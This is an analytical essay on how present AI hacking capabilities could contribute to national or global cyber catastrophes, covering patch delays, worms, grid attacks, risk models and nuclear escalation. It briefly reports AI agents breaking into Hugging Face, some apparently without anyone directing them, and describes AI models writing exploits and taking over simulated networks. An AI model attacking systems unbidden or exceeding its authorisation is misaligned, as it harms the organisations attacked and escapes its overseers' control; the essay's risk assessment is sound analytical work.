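Browsers are close to the best case for defenders, since most Firefox users have to do little more than restart the browser to get Mozilla's weekly updates.

Servers and office equipment take longer to patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government listed as already being used by attackers. The 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it covered in remote-access devices and other equipment at the edge of company networks during the year, with a median time of 32 days. Ransomware gangs often break in through this equipment. When NotPetya struck in June 2017, Microsoft's patch for the Windows flaw it used was already 15 weeks old.

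There is no comparable public figure for how long industrial plants take to patch flaws. Microsoft reported in 2022 that 75 percent of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks had severe, unpatched flaws. This suggests delays of years in many cases, but it doesn't measure how long plants take.

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL shows why the delay can be so long. WolfSSL is a small encryption library used in billions of devices, and the flaw would have let an attacker impersonate a trusted website or server. WolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but an industrial plant's controller that uses the library remains vulnerable until the controller's manufacturer releases an update with the corrected version and the plant's owner installs it. The owner first has to learn that the update exists, test it with the rest of the equipment, and wait until the process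 can stop, which at some plants means waiting for an annual maintenance shutdown.

Some controllers will never be patched because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model. Many older controllers also obey any command that reaches them, because their designers assumed that only trusted people would have access to the network. A patch can't fix this without changing how the controller communicates with everything around it. Replacing the equipment is slow too. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at an even rate, half of today's will still be running in ten years.

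Small utilities may also have nobody to do the work. A village water system might have one operator and no security staff. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations to the project in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the project is mainly for large organisations and software suppliers. A small utility benefits only if its suppliers improve their software and it installs the updates.

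Owners can protect old equipment without patching it. They can disconnect a controller from the internet, change its factory password, or put a device in front of it that lets through only expected commands. These measures would have stopped many of the attacks on American water utilities in 2026. They need no advanced AI and have been standard advice for years, so a limited ability to find flaws is probably not why these utilities have remained vulnerable.

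### Organisation and cost

The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that which side has the advantage depends on how well each side manages complicated systems and how difficult its goal is, not on technology alone. Attackers often appear to be winning because they have simple goals, such as copying some files, and because defenders manage their systems badly. The advantages of a well-run organisation are that it has complete access to its own systems, can check software before using it, and can keep scanning for problems.

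On this view, whether AI favours attackers depends on the target. It might give the advantage to a large bank that uses models to check all its code, but to the criminal when the target is a village water system that never changes its passwords.

Slayton also argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to cause physical damage. She estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel hundreds of millions of dollars, but cost Iran only tens of millions and delayed its nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of the attackers' spending went on intelligence about the plant. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so an AI agent won't find it even if it reads every file on the network.

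This is a good but limited reason to doubt that AI will make attacks like Stuxnet cheap. Slayton found that skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides, and AI is now replacing some of that labour. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton stresses that the figures are rough estimates, and that both sides valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to be put off by the cost.

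### Which forecast is most likely?

Anthropic expects a dangerous "interim period", in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by a world with much safer software. It hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage. A plateau would make this outcome fairly likely for software with active developers and automatic updates. Defenders could search the same code repeatedly with the best available model, and developers could check new code before releasing it, as many of Anthropic's partners already do.

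The most dangerous time would probably be early in the plateau. Open-weight models would be catching up in 2027, giving many more attackers strong tools while thousands of known flaws were still unfixed. The length of this period would depend more on maintainers and owners than on the models. If patching stayed as slow as it is now, defenders would largely waste the head start that restricting the best models gives them.

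Many small utilities and older plants seem unlikely to fully catch up within five or ten years. Attackers can choose their targets, so as well-defended companies improve, more attackers may turn to these utilities and plants. Over a very long plateau, infrastructure probably could catch up, since even old controllers eventually wear out and owners can shield them in the meantime.

Better data from repeated scans of the same program with the same model could show which forecast is right. If defenders are running out of flaws to find, later scans should turn up fewer serious ones. One early sign suggests they are not running out. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied partly on an unpublished flaw, although Mozilla had already searched the browser with the stronger Mythos Preview. Either that search missed the flaw or the developers added it later.

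Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search a program separately and each finds 100 serious flaws. If 80 of those are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100/80 = 125, and together the teams have found 120 of them. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 2,000, and they have found 195. Teams using the same model would find more of the same flaws, so their estimate would cover only the flaws that model can find. But if models stopped improving, those would be the flaws that matter most.

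Tests of whole attacks could be more informative too. Slayton asked an organiser of an NSA defence exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, and learned that nobody had counted, because recording every attempt would have distracted the participants. AI agents leave a complete log of their attempts. AISI could run its simulated networks with the same model attacking and defending, vary how much computing each side gets, and see which side benefits more from extra computing.

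For infrastructure, someone would have to inspect the equipment. Regulators could return a year later to the water utilities that hackers attacked in July 2026 and count the controllers still on the internet with their factory passwords.

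## How could present capabilities lead to a national catastrophe, and how likely is it?

A cyberattack would be a national catastrophe if it killed thousands of people or shut down essential services for weeks. To do that much harm, an attacker would have to hit many targets at once, or one that a whole country depends on, and the damage would have to continue after the first repairs. A water utility that keeps its default passwords is easy to attack, but losing one utility for a day would do far less harm.

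Present AI could contribute to a national catastrophe in four main ways: coordinated attacks on power facilities, malware that spreads by itself, the loss of a supplier that a whole industry relies on, and more simultaneous attacks than anyone can handle. It helps with each of these, but least with breaking physical equipment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. The most relevant survey covers only self-spreading malware, and its respondents thought that AI able to write the most powerful exploits would roughly triple the annual chance of a $10 billion attack.

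### Attacks on many power sites at once

The attacker would probably be a state. Criminals have little reason to cause a long national blackout, since it would earn them nothing and could bring military retaliation. A government might want one at the start of a war, to slow its enemy's army or turn the enemy's public against the fighting.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller attack of this kind, in which a state wants to knock out a large part of the American grid during a crisis without making retaliation certain. About a million customers lose power, and direct losses run to billions of dollars. This would be severe but not a national catastrophe.

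For such a state, AI would mainly save labour. A campaign against 50 power companies used to require enough skilled people to break into 50 networks, keep access to them and read the stolen documents. Agents can now do much of this in parallel. They are much less able to work out how each plant would respond to a harmful command, or to test their predictions without the equipment. A larger campaign is also harder to hide. If each company has a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder before the attack, the chance that none of the 50 notices is about 8 percent (0.95^50), and one company's warning could alert the rest.

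If the equipment survives, engineers can usually restart a grid within a day or two. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025 because of a technical failure, and most of it was restored by the next morning. To cause a blackout lasting several weeks, an attacker would probably have to break machines that the owners can't quickly replace.

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in which malware damages about 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. Some get it back within 24 hours, but the rest wait for weeks. The cost is $243 billion, or nearly $1 trillion in the worst version, according to Greentech Media's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Power Plants Could Cause $1T in Economic Damage*. Lloyd's (2015) also expected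 deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, and electric pumps to stop, disrupting water supplies.

The blackout of August 2003 gives a rough idea of how many people might die. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York, a city of eight million. The same death rate among the 93 million people in Lloyd's scenario would mean about 1,000 deaths. New York's power was out for little more than a day, so several weeks without power could well kill thousands. Lloyd's scenario would therefore probably count as a national catastrophe, but it depends on the attacker destroying dozens of generators, and there is almost no public evidence that AI makes this easier.

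### Destructive code that spreads by itself

A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Many more people might release one than would attack a power grid. A state might do it to paralyse an enemy, a gang to collect ransoms, and a lone hacker out of curiosity. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then put such attacks beyond most individuals, and states have carried out the major ones since.

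Halstead and Righetti, who work at the research group GovAI, argue that the need for what they call an *elite exploit* has been holding most attackers back. Such an exploit spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and works on very widely used software. In 2017, attackers got such exploits without having to develop them. Someone leaked a set of the NSA's exploits in April, and within two months others had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya.

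Present AI has improved most at this step. Mythos Preview's exploit for FreeBSD had nearly all the features of an elite exploit, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to meet Halstead and Righetti's requirement that an exploit reach more than ten million systems. They found no published AI exploit that met all their conditions.

AI helps an attacker less once a worm has been released. Modern security software can detect a computer that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others, and Windows 10 withstood both worms of 2017 much better than older versions did. The attacker also can't easily control where a worm spreads, which should deter a government whose own economy uses the same software but might not deter a hacker who underestimates the damage.

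Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya could each have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to their code. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. For a worm released today, they use a damage range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The upper figure comes from a Lloyd's scenario in which contagious malware infects tens of millions of the world's roughly two billion computers.

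Owners would recover by disconnecting networks, installing an emergency fix and rebuilding machines from backups, which most offices could probably do within weeks. It would be a national catastrophe if one country's hospitals, utilities and payment companies lost their computers at the same time and couldn't provide their services by hand. A worm could cause this without a separate plan for each victim, because most of them use the same few operating systems.

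### Losing a supplier that everyone depends on

The most likely attackers here are extortion gangs, which choose large suppliers because those suppliers' customers press them to pay. A state might attack the same companies to cause disruption. Either attack would take place entirely on ordinary office computers and servers, where the break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already do much of the work.

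A well-run supplier keeps some backups where an intruder can't reach them, even with AI's help. Large suppliers also tend to have better monitoring than small utilities. Criminal gangs have reasons to stop short of catastrophe, because a ruined victim can't pay and a national emergency would bring far more police and intelligence officers after them. But gangs can misjudge how far they can go, as Colonial Pipeline's attackers probably did.

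The effect depends on what the supplier provides. Hospitals could still treat patients when Change Healthcare stopped processing claims, but treatment would suffer if many hospitals lost their patient records and laboratory systems. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital die in normal times, and about 4 in 100 during a ransomware attack. American hospitals have roughly half a million inpatients on a typical day. If half of them are on Medicare, an attack that hit every hospital at once would kill about 2,500 of those patients. The figure could be higher, because neighbouring hospitals couldn't take in patients, or lower, because no supplier serves every hospital.

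In 2023, Lloyd's and Cambridge published a scenario for a cyberattack on payments. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes it as a highly sophisticated attack on several financial organisations at once. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) reports that the $3.5 trillion loss would build up over five years. Infosecurity Magazine puts the loss between $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme.

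Over five years, $3.5 trillion is less than 1 percent of world output. Whether a payments attack would be a national catastrophe depends more on whether people could still buy food and medicine in the first few weeks. Cash, other payment networks and emergency credit would help, though a country that has nearly stopped using cash would have fewer alternatives.

*A Mythos moment* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that the costs of AI-assisted attack and defence may favour attackers. It said the effect on the financial system as a whole would depend on who gets the most advanced tools, who can afford to run them, and what attackers stand to gain.

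### More incidents than responders can handle

The fourth danger is a wave of ordinary attacks, which could happen without anyone planning it. Many gangs could attack hospitals, councils and utilities for money in the same few weeks, perhaps because someone had published a flaw in a product that all these targets use. A state could also start such a wave to distract a country during a crisis. AI helps with almost every part of this, since cheap agents make small targets worth attacking and let each gang attack many of them.

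Recovery depends on a limited number of specialists. In a hypothetical country with 100 response teams, where each incident occupies one team for two weeks, the teams can handle 50 incidents a week. If 40 a week is normal, they have spare capacity for only ten more, so a sudden wave of 1,000 extra incidents would take 100 weeks to clear.

In practice, governments would put hospitals first, bring in help from abroad and leave less urgent victims waiting. Responders can also use AI to find out what an intruder did, but people still have to travel to sites such as pumping stations and replace ruined controllers.

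The British NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Most attacks on small organisations do limited harm, and gangs don't normally coordinate with each other, so a wave of these attacks would cause a large financial loss long before it caused a national catastrophe. A wave would be more dangerous in combination with one of the other three attacks, because the people needed to restore power or hospital services would be busy elsewhere.

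### What the loss scenarios assume

| Scenario | What happens | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, large utility | A state cuts power to about a million customers | Billions of dollars |
| Halstead and Righetti, worst-case worm | WannaCry or NotPetya with modest changes | About $100 billion |
| Lloyd's, American grid | 93 million people lose power, some for weeks | $243 billion to nearly $1 trillion |
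| Lloyd's, payments | Simultaneous attack on several financial organisations | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years |

These figures estimate the damage if an attack succeeds, and are little help in judging how likely such an attack is. Insurers choose extreme but possible scenarios like these to check whether they could pay for a disaster. The figures also cover different periods. Most of a blackout's cost falls within weeks or months, while the payments estimate covers five years of lost output.

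Insurance wouldn't pay for much of the rebuilding. Lloyd's estimated that cyber insurers collected about $9.2 billion in premiums in total in 2022, so most victims of an attack on this scale would have to use their own money or wait for government money.

### Turning steps into a probability

Analysts usually estimate the likelihood of a complicated attack by breaking it into steps. To use invented figures, suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year to cause a national catastrophe by damaging infrastructure. Half of the attempts get into the target's network, a fifth of those reach the controls, a tenth of those cause a lasting physical effect, and 5 percent of those spread into a catastrophe. Multiplying gives 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 catastrophes a year, or about one a century.

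The table shows what happens if AI helps with some of the steps. The last column gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, assuming a steady rate.

| | Attempts a year | Access | Reaching controls | Physical effect | Catastrophic spread | Catastrophes a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Help with attempts and access | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 27% |
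| Help with the two middle steps too | 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.128 | 72% |

Agents have made attempts cheaper and break-ins easier, which is good evidence for the kind of change in the second row. The third row also requires AI to double attackers' success at reaching the controls and at causing lasting physical effects. Laboratory tests provide some evidence for the first, but there is very little for the second.

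If each of the five figures in the first row could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result would typically be off by a factor of about 12 (3^√5). It could easily be anywhere from one catastrophe every 1,200 years to one every eight years. The ratio between two rows is more reliable than either row alone because some errors, such as an error in the number of attempts, affect both.

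### SaferAI's models

SaferAI, a non-profit, has built the most detailed public models of this kind, using a six-step method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each of nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage from a success. They divided the chance of success into as many as 14 stages, such as getting in, gaining privileges and moving between machines. They then multiplied all these figures to get the expected loss per year.

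They first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate each figure for a world in which attackers got no real help from AI. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, up to a certain difficulty. The *uplift* is the expected loss with AI divided by the expected loss without it. In the invented example above, the uplift is 3.2 in the second row and 12.8 in the third.

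Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the attacks, ransomware against small businesses. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their figures. A computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a range of possible losses.

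This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight attacks, including two on power companies, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It seemed to reduce the loss in the other two, spying by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The reduction was also partly an artefact, because the experts gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, and narrowing a range can remove a few very large losses that had been raising the average.

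The simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 couldn't help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits against large power companies, but that a model able to solve every benchmark problem probably could. Models have since become far better at writing exploits, so the 2025 estimate is out of date and probably too low for attacks that start with an exploit. The models still don't show whether an attacker could break the equipment.

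The human experts also expected much more uplift than the simulated ones. For ransomware against small businesses, the increase they estimated could be more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about attacks on power companies, SaferAI's estimates for those attacks would also be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

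They also assume that defences stay the same and that every attacker has full access to the AI, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimate. But the method handles rare disasters badly, which is a serious weakness for assessing national catastrophes. It relies on experts to estimate average damage, and people find it hard to allow for an event that might happen once in a thousand attacks.

A reader of SaferAI's post doubted that multiplying estimates for separate steps was worth the trouble. The reader argued that experts who knew what a model could do might give a better answer if asked directly how much damage to expect, since the number of attacks could jump once an attack became profitable. The reply in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* was that separate steps show where experts disagree, and that relying on only two benchmarks was probably a bigger problem. Both arguments have merit,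 and the risk models are more useful for identifying which step matters most than for predicting next year's losses.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same type of statistical model, a Bayesian network, to help decide how much AI-related cyber risk is too much.

### Why shared software breaks the arithmetic

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one attack is valid even though the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In the invented example, the 0.2 chance of reaching the controls applies only to attackers already in the network. Treating attacks on different targets as independent, however, can make the estimate wrong.

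Suppose 30 power companies each have a 5 percent chance of losing control of their systems during a campaign. On average, 1.5 of them would lose control. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least half of the companies lose control is about two in a trillion.

Now suppose all 30 companies use the same remote-access product, and there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker finds a flaw that gives access to all of them. Each company still has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the average number of failures is still 1.5, but the chance that all 30 fail together is now 5 percent. An analyst who assessed each company separately would miss this difference.

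Real companies fall somewhere in between, because they configure the same product differently and some notice the attack in time. AI may push them towards the second situation, because it makes someone more likely to find a flaw in a widely used product, and agents can exploit the flaw against many customers before they install the fix. Shared software also helps defenders, since a single fix can protect every customer who installs it before being attacked.

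This also makes past incidents a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of small, separate incidents are good evidence of the average loss, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely one flaw is to affect a whole industry.

### What the experts expect

In February 2026, an international panel of experts reported that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The panel's International AI Safety Report noted that agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. This assessment is out of date. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, although no one in the simulation was responding to alarms.

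The NCSC's forecasts are more worrying but aren't about catastrophe. In June its chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology, as ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means about an 80 to 90 percent chance. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that the NCSC expects this to happen at scale. But many brief, minor intrusions would be enough to make the forecast come true.

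Some security researchers doubt that an AI's skill at hacking tests translates into real damage. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in 2025 that such tests don't capture real-world risk, because it also depends on attackers' behaviour and the likely harm. Swanda later worked on SaferAI's risk models, which are meant to account for both. VulnCheck found that attackers had hardly used the flaws Anthropic's models discovered, which lends some support to these doubts.

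The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe in 2026 is very weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Even at the rate of 0.128 catastrophes a year in the last row of the invented example, 88 percent of years would have none. Smaller events are more informative. The same row implies about 2.6 lasting physical effects a year, so there would be only an 8 percent chance of a year with none. In the second row, where AI doesn't help with the later steps, the rate is 0.64 a year, and the chance of a year with none is 53 percent.

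No confirmed AI-assisted attack has yet damaged equipment. On these figures, the absence of such attacks favours the second row over the third by nearly seven to one. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the best models were hard to get for much of the year and owners sometimes mistake sabotage for an accident.

The closest thing to a direct forecast is the survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that at least one data-destroying worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 under two scenarios. In the first, AI had stopped improving at its 2025 level. In the second, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three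 months, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| Median estimate | AI stays at its 2025 level | AI gives hackers elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |

The lower estimates fit the record fairly well, since there was one such worm between 2009 and 2025. The median expert's estimate of total annual worm damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion with elite exploits, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausibly high compared with past damage, so the increase is more informative than the totals.

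Respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030. The survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now say they can't rule out that a freely available model as good as Mythos would reach it. It isn't clear that any model has done so as of December 2026, because nobody has published a test of whether moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits with one. The median respondents thought that safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk, though estimates of how much varied widely.

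A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would usually fall well short of a national catastrophe, as NotPetya did. If one in ten such worms caused a national catastrophe, which is only a guess, the survey's figures would imply an annual chance of about 0.5 to 1.2 percent with the AI of 2025, and 1.5 to 4 percent if elite exploits became widely available. The AI of December 2026 probably falls between these two cases. The other routes would add to this risk. Attacks on the power grid would probably add less than worms do, because their hardest steps have changed least.

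## Could such attacks become a global catastrophe, and what follows for the plateau argument?

A global catastrophe, meaning about ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, would be thousands of times as deadly as the smallest national one. A cyberattack could conceivably kill that many people by cutting off electricity in many countries for so long that people starve, or by convincing a government that a nuclear attack is coming. Both seem very unlikely, and there is little evidence that present AI has made either much more likely. A plateau in December 2026 would therefore leave some risk of AI-assisted catastrophes, but probably very little risk of a cyberattack that ends civilisation.

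An attack could pass the money threshold without killing many people. The most extreme version of Lloyd's payments scenario costs $16 trillion over five years, roughly 3 percent of world output in that time. The IMF expected the COVID-19 pandemic to cost almost as much, and the world economy recovered within a few years. It is harder to say whether a cyberattack could kill ten million people.

### Losing electricity for months

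The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, has done most of the research on what would happen if industry stopped worldwide, which it calls *global catastrophic infrastructure loss*. Without electricity, pumps stop delivering water, refineries stop making fuel and factories stop making fertiliser. Lorries can deliver food only until their fuel runs out, and the crews repairing the grid need the same fuel.

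*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that stored food would last four to seven months. It also estimates harvests of wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat, using a statistical model that compares farms around the world with different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. In the first year, while farmers still have some supplies, yields fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the supplies run out, yields fall by 35 to 48 percent, and by up to 75 percent in some heavily industrialised farming regions. The true losses could be larger, because the model leaves out factors such as the supply of seeds.

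Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used these results in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* to estimate that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their imports of the main crops. They assumed that each country's exports would shrink in proportion to its harvest. Governments might well keep more food at home, as several did when prices rose in 2007 and 2008, and importing countries would then lose more.

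Ten million deaths is about one person in 800, so a food shortage of this size could easily become a global catastrophe. But *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that farming methods that need no industry could feed everyone several times over. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg et al., 2021) describes some of these methods, such as fertilising fields with wood ash, planting more beans and peas, and using animals to pull vehicles. Few people know about these plans, though, and many of the plans are untested.

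For judging cyberattacks, the weakest part of this research is its assumption that electricity fails worldwide. Moersdorf and colleagues list a coordinated cyberattack as one possible cause, along with solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and extreme pandemics, but they don't show how hackers could do it. ALLFED researchers found a much milder result when they modelled a cyberattack on the American grid in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024), after checking their model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. If the grid recovered within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the country shared its food fairly. A nuclear explosion that took a year to recover from could cause famine.

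### How long could a blackout last?

The Iberian blackout of April 2025, which cut off nearly 60 million people, shows how engineers restart an undamaged grid. They first supplied small areas from power stations that can start without outside electricity, then joined these areas together. Some first attempts failed, but Spain had eight such areas running within about three hours, according to Power Peak Digest. The last customers waited about 17 hours for power, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the official account by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe's grid.

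A restart after an attack would probably take longer. Operators would have to work out which control systems they could still trust, and an intruder who remained in the network could undo their work. Axios reported that Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI could also help attackers disable backup systems. If many countries lost power at once, they couldn't draw electricity from their neighbours the way Spain did from France and Morocco. These problems might stretch a blackout from hours to days or even weeks.

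A blackout of many months probably requires broken equipment, especially large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances. In mid-2025, buyers waited about 128 weeks for one, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. American demand for large transformers has more than doubled since 2019, Power Magazine reports, so factories have little spare capacity.

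But these are waiting times in an ordinary market. In an emergency, governments could give damaged grids priority and companies could share spares. After a sniper disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013, the repairs and improvements took about a month. Recovery would be much harder if hundreds of transformers were broken, or if the factories that make them also had no power. Solar storms have destroyed large transformers, but no publicly known cyberattack has, which is a good reason not to treat the two dangers as interchangeable.

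GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, which is $1,000 per person per week. At the same rate, a global attack causing $10 trillion in damage would require roughly a billion people to lose power for ten weeks. The cost per week would probably rise as supplies ran out, so a somewhat smaller blackout might be enough. But GovAI's scenario is already about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far, and the global version would be a hundred times larger than that.

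GovAI found no single technical step that prevents such an attack. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents could help because one operator can run many at once. A global attack would still have to work against many kinds of equipment, since the continental United States alone has over 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Attackers would also need to cause lasting physical damage at many of these sites, which is the step AI has helped with least.

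Few attackers would want to cause a global blackout. The leading states may already be able to carry out GovAI's $100 billion attack, but they fear retaliation, and a worldwide collapse would ruin their own economies too. A group that wanted to destroy civilisation would have no such reason to hold back, but it would need far more help than present models seem able to give. GovAI argues that an AI able to give unskilled attackers this much power would probably create worse dangers in other fields.

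### An intrusion mistaken for the start of a nuclear war

Nuclear powers use some of the same satellites, radars and communication links for both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that this overlap could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side wanted. Suppose a country disables an enemy's early-warning satellite to help its ordinary missiles get past the enemy's defences. The enemy also relies on that satellite to detect a nuclear attack, so its leaders may think one is about to begin. Acton distinguishes three ways in which this could lead to escalation:

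- **Crisis instability.** A government fears that it will lose the ability to retaliate, so it uses its nuclear weapons first.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** A government mistakes an attack with a conventional purpose for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window.** A government fears that it will soon be unable to protect itself in a nuclear war, for instance by shooting down missiles, and escalates while it still can.

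Espionage is especially easy to mistake for sabotage, because spies and saboteurs break into computers in much the same way. A government that finds an intruder in its early-warning network during a crisis may not be able to tell whether the intruder wants to read data or switch the network off.

Governments have misjudged intruders before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers from California and a young Israeli. They had not entered nuclear systems, and investigators found them before anyone retaliated.

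Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, doubt that entanglement is so dangerous. They reject the idea that a government would launch its weapons just because it might otherwise lose them, and they point out that countries have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. A country with missiles hidden in submarines does have little reason to fire first, since it can still retaliate later. But this mainly addresses crisis instability and leaves the risk of a misinterpreted warning, which requires only that leaders make a mistake about what the other side is doing.

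History gives only limited reassurance about such mistakes. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit radar stations that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. This makes the case a much weaker test of Acton's theory than a similar attack between the United States and China would be.

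A nuclear war could kill ten million people within days, and its effects on food could be worse than those of a long blackout. Jehn and colleagues compared the loss of infrastructure with a war in which India and Pakistan use 250 nuclear weapons and the smoke blocks sunlight. Most countries lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports in the war scenario, compared with 25 to 50 percent without electricity.

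Today's AI could increase the danger by making hacking cheaper. That would lead to more intrusions and let more people reach sensitive military networks, so a government would have more chances to misread an intrusion. Some intrusions might come from AI agents that nobody told to attack, like those that broke into Hugging Face. A government that found such agents in its network might assume that another state had sent them.

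Military use of AI is a separate source of danger. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the safeguards needed to manage AI in nuclear systems are not yet in place. But AI could also make false alarms less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information.

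It isn't clear which of these effects is largest. The basic danger comes from shared satellites and frightened leaders. It existed before AI could write an exploit and would continue if AI stopped improving, as would the military's adoption of existing models.

### Two claims about a plateau

People who say that a plateau would make AI safe may mean that it would remove all catastrophic risk from AI, or only *existential risk*, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The first claim is stronger, because a plateau could remove existential risk and still allow terrible disasters.

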